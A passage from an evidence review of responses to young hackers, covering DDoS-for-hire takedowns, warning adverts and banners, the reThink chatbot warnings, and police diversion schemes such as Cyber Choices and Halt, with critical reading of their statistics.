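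In April 2026, a round of Operation PowerOFF involving 21 countries led to four arrests, 25 search warrants and the takedown of 53 domains (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026). Police also sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to suspected users. Paganini (2026) reported in *Operation PowerOFF* that the databases police obtained held over 3 million accounts. If each warning went to the holder of a different account, the warnings covered about 2.5 per cent of accounts, though many accounts may be duplicates or long abandoned.

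Prosecution is far rarer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports more than 11 people charged in Anchorage and Los Angeles over four years, and more than 100 domains seized. A customer might therefore receive a letter but is very unlikely to go to court.

The latest case shows that a booter can survive for years after losing a domain. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice seized NightmareStresser in September 2026, having already seized another of the site's domains in 2022. Security experts said the site had more than 550,000 users.

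Counts of seizures and arrests measure police activity, not whether attacks fell. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the number of attacks might be falling, and gave law enforcement some of the credit. The attacks were also becoming more intense, because of larger botnets and hijacked cloud servers. This pattern would fit casual customers giving up while more capable attackers carried on, but other changes in the market could also produce it.

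### What happens to the person in court

These counts cannot show whether the operator of Titanium Stresser hacked again after leaving custody. Middeldorp and colleagues point out that little research has followed cybercriminals through the justice system and afterwards.

US courts sentenced three men aged 21 and 22 for creating and using the Mirai botnet, whose users had attacked major websites. The men received five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service instead of prison, after helping investigators identify other suspects and helping companies deal with attacks. Their case suggests that prosecution can leave room for legitimate security work, but individual cases show only what is possible. These men had strong reasons to cooperate and may be quite unlike other young offenders.

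### When to prosecute

One argument for prosecution is incapacitation, meaning that an offender in custody or without a computer can do less damage for a while. This helps less when others can easily take the offender's place. If police arrest a booter's operator, his customers can go to a competitor. Arresting someone who has rare skills or holds a criminal group together may prevent more damage.

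Some young suspects may be in that position. In October 2026 police announced the arrest of a 16-year-old boy whom they suspect of running KillSec, a ransomware group. Ransomware gangs lock or steal data and demand payment. *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old* (Lacsina) links the group to about 1,000 suspected attacks, and *16-year-old boy arrested for masterminding KillSec ransomware group* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that police secured at least 110 terabytes of data. If the allegations are true, a talk with his parents would not be enough.

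Victims also have a claim to justice, whether or not punishment reduces future crime. Courts can establish what happened and order compensation. In 2015 a 17-year-old who admitted a denial-of-service attack and another offence had to pay his victim more than £1,000, on top of a 12-month sentence.

The case against prosecuting under-18s for a minor first offence is that most young hackers soon stop anyway, while a criminal record may encourage further offending, as labelling theory predicts. A record may also count against a teenager who applies for security jobs, where he could use his skills legally. Compensation can be a burden too. A court ordered one of the Mirai offenders to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University, a sum few people in their early twenties could ever pay.

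Police already make this distinction to some extent. According to Vu and colleagues, police tend to pursue the operators of booters rather than the customers, who police believe are mostly minors and better suited to prevention.

The booter studies strengthen the case against making an example of first-time customers, since even widely reported sentences had no consistent effect on other people's attacks. They weaken the case for prosecuting serious offenders much less, because prosecution can stop them from offending and bring justice for victims even if it doesn't deter anyone else. For a minor first offence, a warning or diversion is a more sensible starting point. The hard cases are in between, such as a 15-year-old who has caused serious damage but has never had a warning.

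### What booter customers can show about skilled teenagers

Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, which hides a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Vu and colleagues see this as a sign that the users were relatively unskilled. The data do not include ages, so nobody can separate teenagers' visits or attacks from adults'.

Such customers depend on a supplier, so seizing the supplier's website can stop them from launching an attack for a few weeks. The studies are therefore good evidence that inconvenience matters to casual offenders, at least until they find another supplier. A teenager who can write his own tools has no supplier whose website the police could seize. He may also understand the law better, in which case telling him that attacks are illegal would add little.

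The operators are a somewhat closer match, and many of them started as customers. Nearly half of those whose sites were seized in the first wave did not return, but everyone hit in the second wave did. The second wave mostly hit people who had already rebuilt once, so seizures may drive out only the less committed operators. Operators also earn money from their sites, so they are a poor guide to teenagers who break into systems out of curiosity.

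## Do warnings shown at the moment of temptation work?

A teenager who wants to knock an opponent out of an online game may start by searching for "booter". Police can buy an advert that appears with the results and warns him that such attacks are illegal. Unlike most news of other people's arrests, the advert reaches him while he is looking for a way to offend, perhaps seconds before he would have paid for an attack.

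These adverts are a form of situational crime prevention, which tries to change the circumstances in which people offend rather than the people themselves. Its methods make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, reduce provocations, or take away excuses. A search advert mainly takes away the excuse of not knowing the law, which is an easy excuse to make for offences committed online. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, point out that teachers, parents and friends will correct a pupil who throws a brick through a school window, but may not respond so clearly to one who floods the school's servers with traffic. If a teenager already knows the law, an advert could only remind him of the risk or of the people he would hurt.

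### The British search adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booter-related terms. The adverts said that denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared the number of attacks on British targets with the number elsewhere.

During 2017, attacks on both the UK and the United States grew, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1, which is practically flat. Attacks on several other European countries also kept growing until police took down Webstresser in April 2018. Attacks on the UK stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts ended, then jumped and began to grow again.

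Collier and colleagues think the adverts kept new customers away. Booter users told each other that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, and the adverts contradicted this just as newcomers were getting curious. The researchers do not see this as classical deterrence. In a University of Cambridge article, Ben Collier described the effect as "a little tap on the shoulder" and added that it might not work on people who were already involved. Richard Clayton, another of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2020) that the campaign had cost the agency less than £10,000.

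Attacks stopped growing but did not fall, and growth resumed within months, so the study's description of a "clear and lasting reduction" is too strong. This is also a single result from one country, and anything else that held down British attacks in those months would have looked the same. For example, the vDOS sentencing came just before the adverts started. The drop that followed it was too short to explain why attacks stayed flat for half a year, but it shows that the adverts were not the only thing that could have affected attacks at the time.

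### A larger test in six countries

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested seven later campaigns that police in six European countries ran in 2021 and early 2022. They compared these countries with Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, which had no such campaigns. Their data covered 2,061,759 attacks and came from the same Cambridge decoy servers as the British result.

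They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one place with the change in another. Suppose weekly attacks fall from 1,000 to 900 in a country with adverts, a drop of 10 per cent. Over the same period, they fall from 500 to 400 in a similar country without adverts, a drop of 20 per cent. If attacks in the first country had also fallen by 20 per cent, it would have had 800 a week. It had 900, so the method would estimate that the adverts increased attacks by 12.5 per cent.

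This calculation assumes that, without the adverts, attacks would have changed by the same percentage in both countries. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether attacks in the two countries followed similar trends before the adverts ran. Moneva and Leukfeldt dropped the European countries whose earlier trends did not match, which left three or four comparison countries for each campaign.

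| Campaign | Estimated effect on attacks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January to April 2021 | +5.8% | No |
| Netherlands, August to December 2021 | +29.6% | Yes |
| Denmark, December 2021 to March 2022 | −26.9% | No |
| Finland, same period | +14.1% | No |
| Norway, same period (ended early) | −7.4% | No |
| Portugal, same period | −36.1% | Yes |
| Sweden, same period | +3.1% | No |

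Only two of the seven estimates are statistically significant. They point in opposite directions, and there are reasons to doubt both. In Portugal, the week-by-week estimates were mostly positive because the baseline week had unusually few attacks. The second Dutch campaign had only a short "before" period, which the first campaign may have influenced. Even if none of the campaigns had any effect, seven independent tests would have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

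The other five estimates do not prove that the adverts did nothing. The Norwegian one is so imprecise that it is compatible with either a fall or a rise of a third. Google stopped the Norwegian police's campaign early for allegedly breaking the company's advertising rules. Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term, and that police should not justify them solely as a way to reduce cybercrime.

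### Why the two studies disagree

Police visits may account for part of the British result. The National Crime Agency was also visiting suspected offenders at home and running workshops at the time, so the attack counts can't show how much of the effect came from the adverts. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest the combination may have worked where adverts alone did not. They report that the British adverts appeared only about 12,700 times in January 2018 and drew 517 clicks, which seems a small campaign to stop a whole country's growth in attacks by itself.

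Another difficulty is that the adverts reach attackers in one country, while the data show where the victims are. In one leaked booter database, 731 of 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets (48 per cent) came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, adverts that stopped a fifth of Dutch attackers would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 10 per cent. The European study could easily miss an effect of that size. But the British study had the same problem, so this mismatch does not explain why the effect there was so visible.

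The state of the market may matter more. If adverts work by keeping newcomers away, their effect should be clearest when many newcomers are arriving, as seems to have been the case in 2018. Adverts may also have had less effect by the time of the 2022 seizures because more people already knew that booters were illegal. Vu and colleagues found that HackForums users claimed booters were legal far less often by then than five years earlier.

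The two studies also measured different things. Collier and colleagues looked at growth in attacks, whereas the main European estimates compare average levels over a few months, which would reflect a slowdown only gradually. When Moneva and Leukfeldt plotted the trends, attacks generally continued as before or turned downward during the campaigns, as in Sweden, where a rising trend became a falling one. These trends fit the British result slightly better, but that comparison rests on looking at trend lines rather than on a formal test.

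The British result may also have been a coincidence. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest it may not have been robust, since it did not recur in later data from the same source. Their own study deserves more weight because it covers more campaigns and countries and uses a more careful comparison. The adverts may well have helped in 2018, but police can't count on them to reduce attacks. They may still be worth buying for a few thousand pounds, since even a small effect could cover the cost and nobody gets a criminal record from seeing an advert.

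### Which wording drew clicks

Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon used the first Dutch campaign to compare four messages. After a short pilot, the adverts ran for 14 weeks in 2021, appearing 71,475 times and drawing 4,457 clicks. Google rotated the messages but did not assign them at random. The click rates below cover only adverts in the top row of the search results, because people click more on the first results.

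| Type of message | Headline, translated from Dutch | Clicks per 100 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | 9.3 |
| Deterrent | A DDoS attack is illegal | 7.6 |
| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | 7.0 |
| Reorienting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | 5.4 |

Readers of the social advert were then asked whether they wanted friends to be unable to play because of a prank. This advert drew significantly more clicks than the deterrent advert, which was based on the British one. Moneva and colleagues relate this to social learning theory, since the message implies that other players will disapprove. The gap between the deterrent and informative adverts could be due to chance. The reorienting advert, which suggested training to win fairly, did worst.

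Click counts don't show whether the social message prevents the most attacks. Someone who reads "A DDoS attack is illegal" has already received the warning and has no need to click, so an advert that gets few clicks could still change the most minds. "Do you want to DDoS a game?" might attract clicks from people who hope that the link leads to a booter.

About 85 per cent of those who clicked left the linked page immediately, and the rest stayed for an average of 17 or 18 seconds. It made no difference whether the page featured a police officer or the head of an e-sports company. Moneva and colleagues suggest keeping such pages short and putting the effort into the adverts.

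It is also unclear how many teenagers saw the adverts. Google puts under-18s in the same "unknown" age group as adults whose age it can't determine. Some searchers may have had no interest in attacking anyone. Searches jumped on 22 March 2021, when a large attack hit the Netherlands, and the extra searchers may have included victims and people following the news.

Police forces nevertheless present clicks as results. The Dutch National Police's *Police use Google Ads to combat cybercrime* calls the results "substantial" because the adverts had appeared more than 360,000 times and drawn more than 27,000 clicks. The adverts cost over €60,000, so if 85 per cent of those visitors also left immediately, the police paid about €15 for each one who stayed. In 2020 a senior manager at the National Crime Agency called its renewed campaign, aimed at males aged 13 to 22, a "great success". The evidence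 he gave Krebs on Security was 5.32 million appearances and more than 57,000 clicks in a month. These figures show that the adverts reached people, but not that anyone decided against an attack.

### Warning banners on decoy computers

Researchers can observe behaviour more directly by setting up decoy computers for intruders to break into. Some show a banner saying, for example, that the system is monitored or that unauthorised access is a crime, while others show no banner. The researchers record how long intruders stay, what they type and whether they come back.

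The review by Moneva and colleagues found mixed results. Deterrent banners had no effect on repeat intrusions, except for a very small one in one experiment. In a 2014 experiment by Maimon and colleagues and a later replication, intruders who saw a banner left sooner, but another study has since contested this finding. Some banners reduced the number or type of commands that intruders entered, and others did not.

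The biggest doubt is whether the intruders were human. Automated programs can break into computers too, and they have no conscience or fear of prison for a warning to appeal to. If programs carried out most of the recorded intrusions, we can learn little from the experiments about whether warnings work on people. The banners also appear only after someone has broken in, later than a search advert would.

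### Warnings on pornography sites

The best evidence that a warning can change behaviour comes from a different kind of offence. Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and colleagues built a working bodybuilding website that carried adverts for a fake pornography site. When a visitor clicked on an advert, the researchers randomly sent him either straight to the fake site's entrance or to a full-screen warning first, and recorded whether he then tried to enter.

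CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme reviews, describes the first trial, in which the fake site claimed to show women just over the legal age. The researchers used this as a stand-in for child abuse material for legal and ethical reasons. Of the 100 visitors who saw no warning, 73 per cent tried to enter. Of the 99 who read that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest, 48 per cent did, about a third fewer. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, describes the effect of deterrent messages as a halving, which is more than this comparison supports.

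Two further trials gave similar results. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised a site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women. Sixty per cent of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43 per cent after a text warning and 38 per cent after a text warning with an animation. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) found that three-quarters of visitors who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw one. Deterrent and therapeutic messages both worked, and adding images did not help. The deterrent message had the largest estimated effect.

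These were randomised trials, so we can be fairly confident that the warnings caused the differences. But the trials were small, aimed at adult men, and measured a single decision on a single visit. A man who turned back could have found similar material elsewhere soon afterwards. The warnings may have had clearer effects than the police adverts partly because they were much harder to ignore than a search advert. They covered the screen, and visitors had to dismiss them before going on.

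A warning on Pornhub provides a far larger test. From February 2021, users in the UK who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material saw a message that said this material was illegal and directed them to a confidential helpline. In March 2022 the site added a simple chatbot that offered the same help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 4.4 million warnings up to August 2023.

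In the year of detailed data, almost 82 per cent of the sessions with a warning had only one. Scanlan and colleagues take this as a sign that most users stopped searching for such material. However, a session covers only one browser, so someone who came back in a private window or on another device would start a new session. Someone who moved to another site would appear to have stopped. Many people might also have made only one such search even without a warning.

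The share of searches that triggered a warning fell over the project. The operators once switched the chatbot off for about a month, which allowed a rough comparison. Warnings followed 101 of every 100,000 searches in July 2021, before the chatbot was introduced. The figure was 80 in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and about 88 in July 2023, when it was off. This suggests the chatbot helped a little. But the share also fell by 13 per cent between the two Julys without the chatbot, so something else also contributed. That could have been the warning itself, its new wording in 2023, or a change in the mix of people using the site.

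The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* says the chatbot "has led to a decrease" in these searches. The foundation, a British charity, developed the chatbot with another charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. The data don't establish this effect, because Scanlan and colleagues had no figures from before the first warning appeared and no comparison group.

Very few users accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the helpline's website, roughly one visit for every 5,700 appearances. Helpline staff linked at least 68 calls and chats to the project. Even a few dozen people seeking help may justify the cost for an offence this serious.

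Interest in the chatbot also faded, especially after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that some users had seen the message too often. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of security warnings, describes this as habituation, a weaker response to a repeated stimulus. Habituation can affect even a new warning if the warning resembles familiar ones. Scanlan and colleagues recommend changing the message from time to time, particularly for people who have seen it before.

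Warnings can also upset people who meant no harm. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, and several people contacted the helpline in a panic, afraid they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Others were angry and wanted staff to remove the warning. In the evaluators' sample, the chatbot handled about half of the typed conversations badly, including some with users who said they had done nothing wrong. AI companies that warn suspected jailbreakers would also risk warning innocent users, and a more frightening message would upset those users more.

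## Does police diversion reduce reoffending?

Once police know who a young hacker is, they can write to him, visit him at home or invite him to a workshop. This is diversion, which means dealing with an offender, or someone at risk of offending, outside the courts, usually through a warning, a task or a programme. British police have dealt with some hackers this way since at least 2014. Cyber Prevent teams run the national programme, Cyber Choices.

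### From referral to workshop

A local police force, or a regional organised crime unit shared by several forces, refers someone to the national team. An officer then assesses the risk that the person will offend and the reasons for that risk, consulting other agencies if necessary. The National Crime Agency describes the plans as individual. A plan might involve parents or a school in closer supervision, or direct the person to a charity, a course or a legal way to use technical skills.

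Bada and colleagues describe how police use cease-and-desist letters and visits. A letter asks the recipient to stop a particular activity, such as buying attacks from a booter, and warns of prosecution. It may arrive by post or email, or an officer may deliver it during a visit. Visiting officers discuss the suspected activity, the law and legal ways to use the same skills. They also mention that police can seize computers and that an offender may lose internet access. In 2014, police made 80 such visits to buyers of the Blackshades remote-access tool.

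Workshops last a full day, and security companies and training providers help run them. The day includes talks on the law, training and jobs, with separate material for parents or carers. Police invite people partly based on how serious an officer thinks their behaviour is.

In the survey by Bada and colleagues, people were more likely to recall careers advice from a workshop than from a visit, and less likely to recall questions about their past behaviour. Of the 23 people who answered about a visit, 20 recalled questions about their past behaviour and 13 recalled careers advice. Of the 11 who answered about a workshop, six recalled questions about the past and eight recalled careers advice.

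Some people referred to the programme may have received none of this. In some early cases, the national team had no confirmation that local officers had carried out the plan, but assumed in its evaluation that they had.

### What the 2026 evaluation found

In September 2025 the National Crime Agency checked the Police National Computer, the UK's main database of criminal records, for proven offences committed by 1,041 people since their referral. Six people (0.58 per cent) had committed a new offence under the Computer Misuse Act, and 144 (13.83 per cent) had committed a new offence of any kind.

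| Age at referral | People | With any new proven offence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | 262 | 26 (9.9%) |
| 14 or 15 | 371 | 72 (19.4%) |
| 16 or 17 | 209 | 29 (13.9%) |
| 18 to 24 | 143 | 17 (11.9%) |
| 25 and over | 56 | 0 |

So the people in this programme were far more likely to get a record for another crime than for hacking. Those with a violent past were especially likely to reoffend. Of the 28 people with an earlier offence of common assault, 16 reoffended (57 per cent), compared with about 13 per cent of everyone else. The rates were similar for people with an earlier offence of criminal damage (15 of 27) or battery (13 of 26). Of the 15 people with an earlier fraud offence, six reoffended (40 per cent).

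The agency suggests that officers could treat violence and criminal damage as signs that someone needs closer follow-up. This seems reasonable for crime in general, but it may not help identify future hackers. The new offences could be of any kind, so a boy with a record for assault may have committed another assault. Six computer offenders are too few to analyse separately. The agency also picked out the five earlier offences with the highest reoffending rates, so some of those rates are probably high by chance.

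### Why the low rates do not show an effect

The agency compares the 13.83 per cent with national reoffending rates of 32.9 per cent for under-18s and 25.8 per cent for adults. It averages the two to get 29.35 per cent, as if half the participants were adults. In fact, 842 were under 18 and 199 were adults, so the benchmark should be:

(842 × 32.9 + 199 × 25.8) ÷ 1,041 = 31.5 per cent

This makes the programme look slightly better, with a rate 56 per cent below the benchmark instead of 53 per cent. The agency acknowledges that a weighted figure would have been better.

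Even with a more accurate benchmark, the groups aren't comparable. Police can refer someone to Cyber Choices for a minor offence that never led to a charge, or because he seems at risk. Such people would probably have had a lower reoffending rate than convicted offenders even if nobody had contacted them.

The uneven follow-up is a smaller problem. The agency argues that its comparison is cautious because it followed most participants for longer than the usual year. That is true of people referred in the early years, but those referred in April 2025 had only about five months to reoffend, and the agency did not allow the usual extra six months for cases to reach the record. It could have counted offences in the first year after each referral, as it suggests doing in future.

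There is no national reoffending rate for hacking offences, so the agency uses the 1.14 per cent of teenagers in the Millennium Cohort Study who kept offending online. It concludes that participants, at 0.58 per cent, reoffended at about half this rate. However, the 1.14 per cent is based on self-reports and the 0.58 per cent on proven offences, so the second figure would be much lower even if the two groups behaved identically.

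The agency calls the benchmark conservative because people known to the police tend to persist more than the general population. That is a fair point, but the difference in measurement biases the comparison the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger. If only one in 50 participants who hacked again ended up with a proven offence, the six on record would represent 300 people, or 29 per cent of the cohort. Detection may be more likely for people the police already know, but even a rate of one in ten would mean 60 people.

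The difference could also be due to chance. At the benchmark rate of 1.14 per cent, about 12 participants would have had a new computer offence instead of six. With numbers this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the participants' rate runs from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, which includes the benchmark.

Cyber Choices may still work. The evaluation shows that very few participants are later convicted of hacking, which is useful when deciding whether to prosecute a first offence. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the low rate is due to the programme.

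### What participants told researchers

The Cambridge survey by Bada and colleagues comes closer to measuring behaviour, but only 23 of the 182 people invited replied. Most gave more than one reason for what they had done. Thirteen said it was for fun, 12 found it an interesting challenge, ten wanted to improve their skills and eight wanted to prove themselves to others. Five mentioned revenge, only two mentioned money, and one wrote of feeling "worthless and depressed and lonely".

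The researchers asked how often each person had engaged in 14 kinds of activity before and after the police contacted them. They scored each answer from 0 (never) to 4 (daily) and added up the scores. Someone who cheated in games every day and bought booter attacks every week would score 7, close to the average before contact.

| | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop (12 people) | 10.8 | 0.5 |
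| Did not attend a workshop (11 people) | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Both groups reported significantly less offending after the contact, and nobody's score went up. Of the 20 people who answered for this later period, 14 reported no offending, four reported one-off acts, and two had carried on with more than one activity.

The table is weak evidence that workshops work much better than letters and visits. Scores fell by about ten points among those who attended a workshop and by two among the others, but the workshop group's starting score was high mainly because one person reported a very large amount of offending. Afterwards the two groups' scores were practically the same, and three of the six people who reported further offending had attended a workshop. Ten of the 12 who attended had also had a police visit, so the comparison is largely about what a workshop adds to a visit. With so few replies,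 the survey could only have detected a very large benefit.

The fall in both groups is also hard to attribute to the police. People had to remember how they behaved before the contact, sometimes years earlier. Their worst period may well have prompted the contact, so some fall might have followed anyway. When asked why they had stopped or cut down, three people mentioned the police contact directly and seven gave related reasons, such as learning that the activity was illegal or harmful. Six gave other reasons, mostly to do with growing up. At least two had stopped before the police contacted them.

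If the visits helped, fear of being caught may not have been the reason. Twelve people felt more likely to be caught after the contact and two felt less likely, but these beliefs had no significant relationship with later offending. Awareness of the law rose more clearly. Nine of 22 people said they were fairly or very aware of the Computer Misuse Act before any contact, compared with 16 of 20 after a visit and all ten who answered after a workshop. That would fit Matza's idea that young offenders rely on excuses, though people can learn about a law without changing what they do.

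Most participants also felt that police had treated them well. Eighteen of 19 said officers had listened to them, even though nine had expected to be arrested. People who resented a visit may not have replied.

### Diversion for ordinary youth crime

Researchers have studied diversion for shoplifting, vandalism and similar offences for decades, with much larger groups and some randomised trials. A systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration pooled studies of police-led diversion for young people. According to the National Crime Agency, the review found that diversion reduced reoffending by an average of 13 per cent compared with the traditional justice process. If 33 of every 100 young people reoffend after the traditional process, about 29 would reoffend after diversion.

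The agency applied this reduction to the national reoffending rate for under-18s, 32.9 per cent, and got 28.6 per cent. It found a rate of only 15.1 per cent in Cyber Choices, which it takes as a sign that the programme may do better than typical diversion. But if the programme caused the whole gap between 32.9 and 15.1 per cent, it would be about four times as effective as the average in the Campbell review. Most of the gap is more likely to come from differences between the people in Cyber Choices and those in the national figures.

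A newer review, *Informal approaches to Pre-court diversion* (Keenan, Hedges and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect. It examined programmes without formal sanctions, such as an agreement to apologise to the victim. From nine studies, it estimated that these programmes reduced offending by 30 per cent, and that the benefit was greater for children in their first contact with the justice system and for those who had committed only minor offences. Many young hackers would fit both descriptions.

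Keenan and colleagues rate their confidence in this estimate as low, at two out of five. They judged five of the nine studies to be low quality and the other four moderate. Much of the research comes from the United States, some of it from the 1970s and 1980s. The review leaves out mentoring and education programmes because other reviews in the same series cover them, so its estimate applies better to a police warning than to a day of talks and careers advice.

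Van Delft, Zeijlmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *The effectiveness of the Dutch juvenile diversion program Halt* that other reviews have found no overall effect, and that most studies compare diversion with formal processing while few compare it with doing nothing. If diversion is better than court only because it does less harm, the police might get the same result by catching a teenager, telling his parents and doing nothing more.

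The Dutch justice ministry tested that possibility in 2003 and 2004 with an experiment on Halt, the country's main diversion programme for those aged 12 to 17. Participants avoid a criminal record by completing up to 20 hours of work or learning assignments, apologising to the victim and, where possible, paying for the damage. The researchers randomly assigned 465 young offenders to Halt and 479 to a control group. The control group visited a Halt office with their parents and filled in a questionnaire, but received no programme or other punishment.

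The original analysis, published in 2006, found no significant difference in overall reoffending, although vandalism was more common in the Halt group. *The effects of a restorative justice programme (Halt) on educational outcomes* (Vooren, Rud and colleagues, 2022) was less favourable. It linked 815 of the participants to national records and allowed for those who had dropped out of Halt. Excluding the dropouts would have been misleading because they differed from those who finished. For example, they were older and fewer of them lived with two parents.

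Vooren and colleagues therefore first compared everyone assigned to Halt with everyone assigned to the control group. After adjusting for age, type of offence and other characteristics, they found that assignment to Halt raised the share who reoffended within a year by 5.4 percentage points. But assignment raised participation by only about 81 percentage points. If Halt affected only those who took part, it raised their reoffending by 5.4 ÷ 0.807, or 6.7 percentage points, which is a 39 per cent increase on the base rate of 17.1 per cent. Participants were also 9 percentage points less likely to enter higher education.

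The increase in reoffending is barely statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to an increase of about 13 points. That is too uncertain to conclude that Halt causes crime, but two analyses of the same randomised trial found no sign that Halt reduced reoffending. The trial is better evidence on how diversion compares with doing nothing than anything available on Cyber Choices.

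Vooren and colleagues suggest that the assignments may have worked like a small fine. In an Israeli experiment, day-care centres began charging parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they felt they had paid for it. A teenager who has spent eight hours cleaning might likewise feel that the matter is settled. The first Halt meeting also took place one or two months after the offence, which may have weakened the connection between the two. Vooren and colleagues recommend making Halt more punitive, but the Halt experiment did not test a harsher version, and its results would equally support doing less.

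About 17 per cent of the Dutch control group, young offenders who did not take part in Halt, reoffended within a year. In Britain, 15 per cent of under-18s in Cyber Choices reoffended, mostly over longer periods. The countries record crime differently, so these rates are not directly comparable. But a rate of around 15 per cent is not surprising for teenagers who have committed minor offences, with or without a programme.

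Halt has changed since 2004, and van Delft and colleagues are running a new trial in which they plan to randomly assign 1,300 young people to Halt or to no further intervention. Participants will report their own offences, including online ones, at the start, after 100 days and after a year. The researchers will also check police and court records two years after referral. Recruitment was due to take about a year from 2024, so the full results are unlikely before 2027.

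Even this trial may miss a modest benefit. The researchers expect about 17 per cent of participants to have further police contact within two years, and they designed the trial to detect a difference of 6.3 percentage points. A 13 per cent reduction, like the one in the Campbell review, would be a difference of only about 2 points. The self-reports may be more sensitive because they include many more offences. The trial excludes Hack_Right, the Dutch programme for young hackers, so it will provide only indirect evidence about that group.

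### How diversion can draw in too many people

A diversion programme can take in people whom police would otherwise have let go, which criminologists call net-widening. Suppose police catch 100 boys for minor hacking each year, and normally prosecute 20 and let 80 go after a brief talk. They then set up a programme and send 60 boys to it, including 10 they would have prosecuted and 50 they would have let go. The programme is a milder response than court for the 10, but a heavier one than a brief talk for the 50.

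Whether this does more good than harm depends on how the programme affects the 50. If it offers them help they would not otherwise have received, that help could be the best part of the scheme. If its effects resemble those Vooren and colleagues found for Halt, the harm to the 50 could outweigh the benefit to the ten. Bada and colleagues also list labelling and higher status among friends as ways prevention can backfire.

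Net-widening also makes a programme look more successful. Suppose 35 per cent of the boys whom police would have prosecuted go on to reoffend, compared with 10 per cent of those they would have let go. If the programme has no effect, eight or nine of its 60 participants will reoffend, or about 14 per cent. That would look like a large improvement on the 35 per cent for boys who normally go to court.

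Some of this is probably happening in Cyber Choices. The youngest child referred in 2024 was seven, and children under ten are below the age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales, so there was no prosecution to divert that child from. Police also sometimes contact people who may have done nothing wrong. One participant in the Cambridge survey, who worked in IT, said officers had failed to realise that the job involved tools that others might use maliciously. Possessing such tools is an offence only if prosecutors can prove that the owner meant to misuse them.

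That is no reason to abandon early contact. A single conversation that leaves no criminal record harms an innocent person much less than a prosecution would, and the workshops are voluntary. But officers could record what they would have done with each person without the programme. The agency could then report results separately for those it kept out of court and those it would otherwise have left alone.

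### Two hackers whom police already knew

The opposite mistake is to do too little for someone who goes on to cause serious damage. Between 31 August and 3 September 2024, Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair broke into the computer systems of Transport for London, which runs most of the city's public transport. Trains and buses kept running, but 148 systems stopped working, including the one for booking transport for disabled Londoners. All 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords. According to the National Crime Agency, the attack cost Transport for London £29 million.

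Police knew both of them before the attack. The Chiswick Calendar's *Teenagers who hacked TfL causing millions of pounds of damage jailed* reports that Flowers received a cease-and-desist order for minor cybercrime in October 2023, shortly after he turned 16. Less than a year later, he helped to attack Transport for London. When police arrested him in September 2024, he was also hacking two American healthcare companies. Police had first arrested Jubair in February 2021, when he was 14. In 2023 he received a youth rehabilitation order, a community sentence for young offenders, for hacking with a group called Lapsus$, whose targets included Nvidia and BT.

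Flowers and Jubair pleaded guilty in June 2026, on the day their trial was due to start, to conspiring to commit the most serious offence in the Computer Misuse Act (Judiciary of England and Wales, *R v Flowers and Jubair*, 2026). In July the judge sentenced Flowers, then 18, and Jubair, then 20, to five and a half years in prison each. The judge attributed the attack partly to "selfish bravado" rather than purely to money (Poireault, *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed*, 2026). The court heard that both had few offline friends and spent most of their time online unsupervised. Jubair's lawyers said older criminals had in effect groomed him.

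A warning did not stop Flowers, and neither an arrest nor a court sentence stopped Jubair, so the case supports prosecution no more than it supports diversion. It is also weak evidence of how often either approach fails, because a teenager who receives a letter and gives up hacking never makes the news. It is unclear whether anyone offered Flowers or Jubair a workshop, a mentor or other continuing support. A letter alone could hardly have made up for the lack of friends and supervision described in court.

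The case does show a weakness in how the National Crime Agency measures success. Even if Flowers was among the 1,041 people in its evaluation, his August 2024 attack on Transport for London would probably not have counted as a proven offence, because he pleaded guilty nine months after the agency collected its data. Complicated hacking cases take years to reach a verdict, so a count of proven offences is likely to miss recent attacks, including some of the most damaging.

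## What do mentors and company placements add?

Police can tell a teenager to stop hacking in a single letter or visit, but his friends, habits and free time usually stay the same. Mentoring programmes try to change these by putting him in regular contact with an adult, often someone who works in computer security. Some also place him at a company for a while.

### What a mentor is supposed to change

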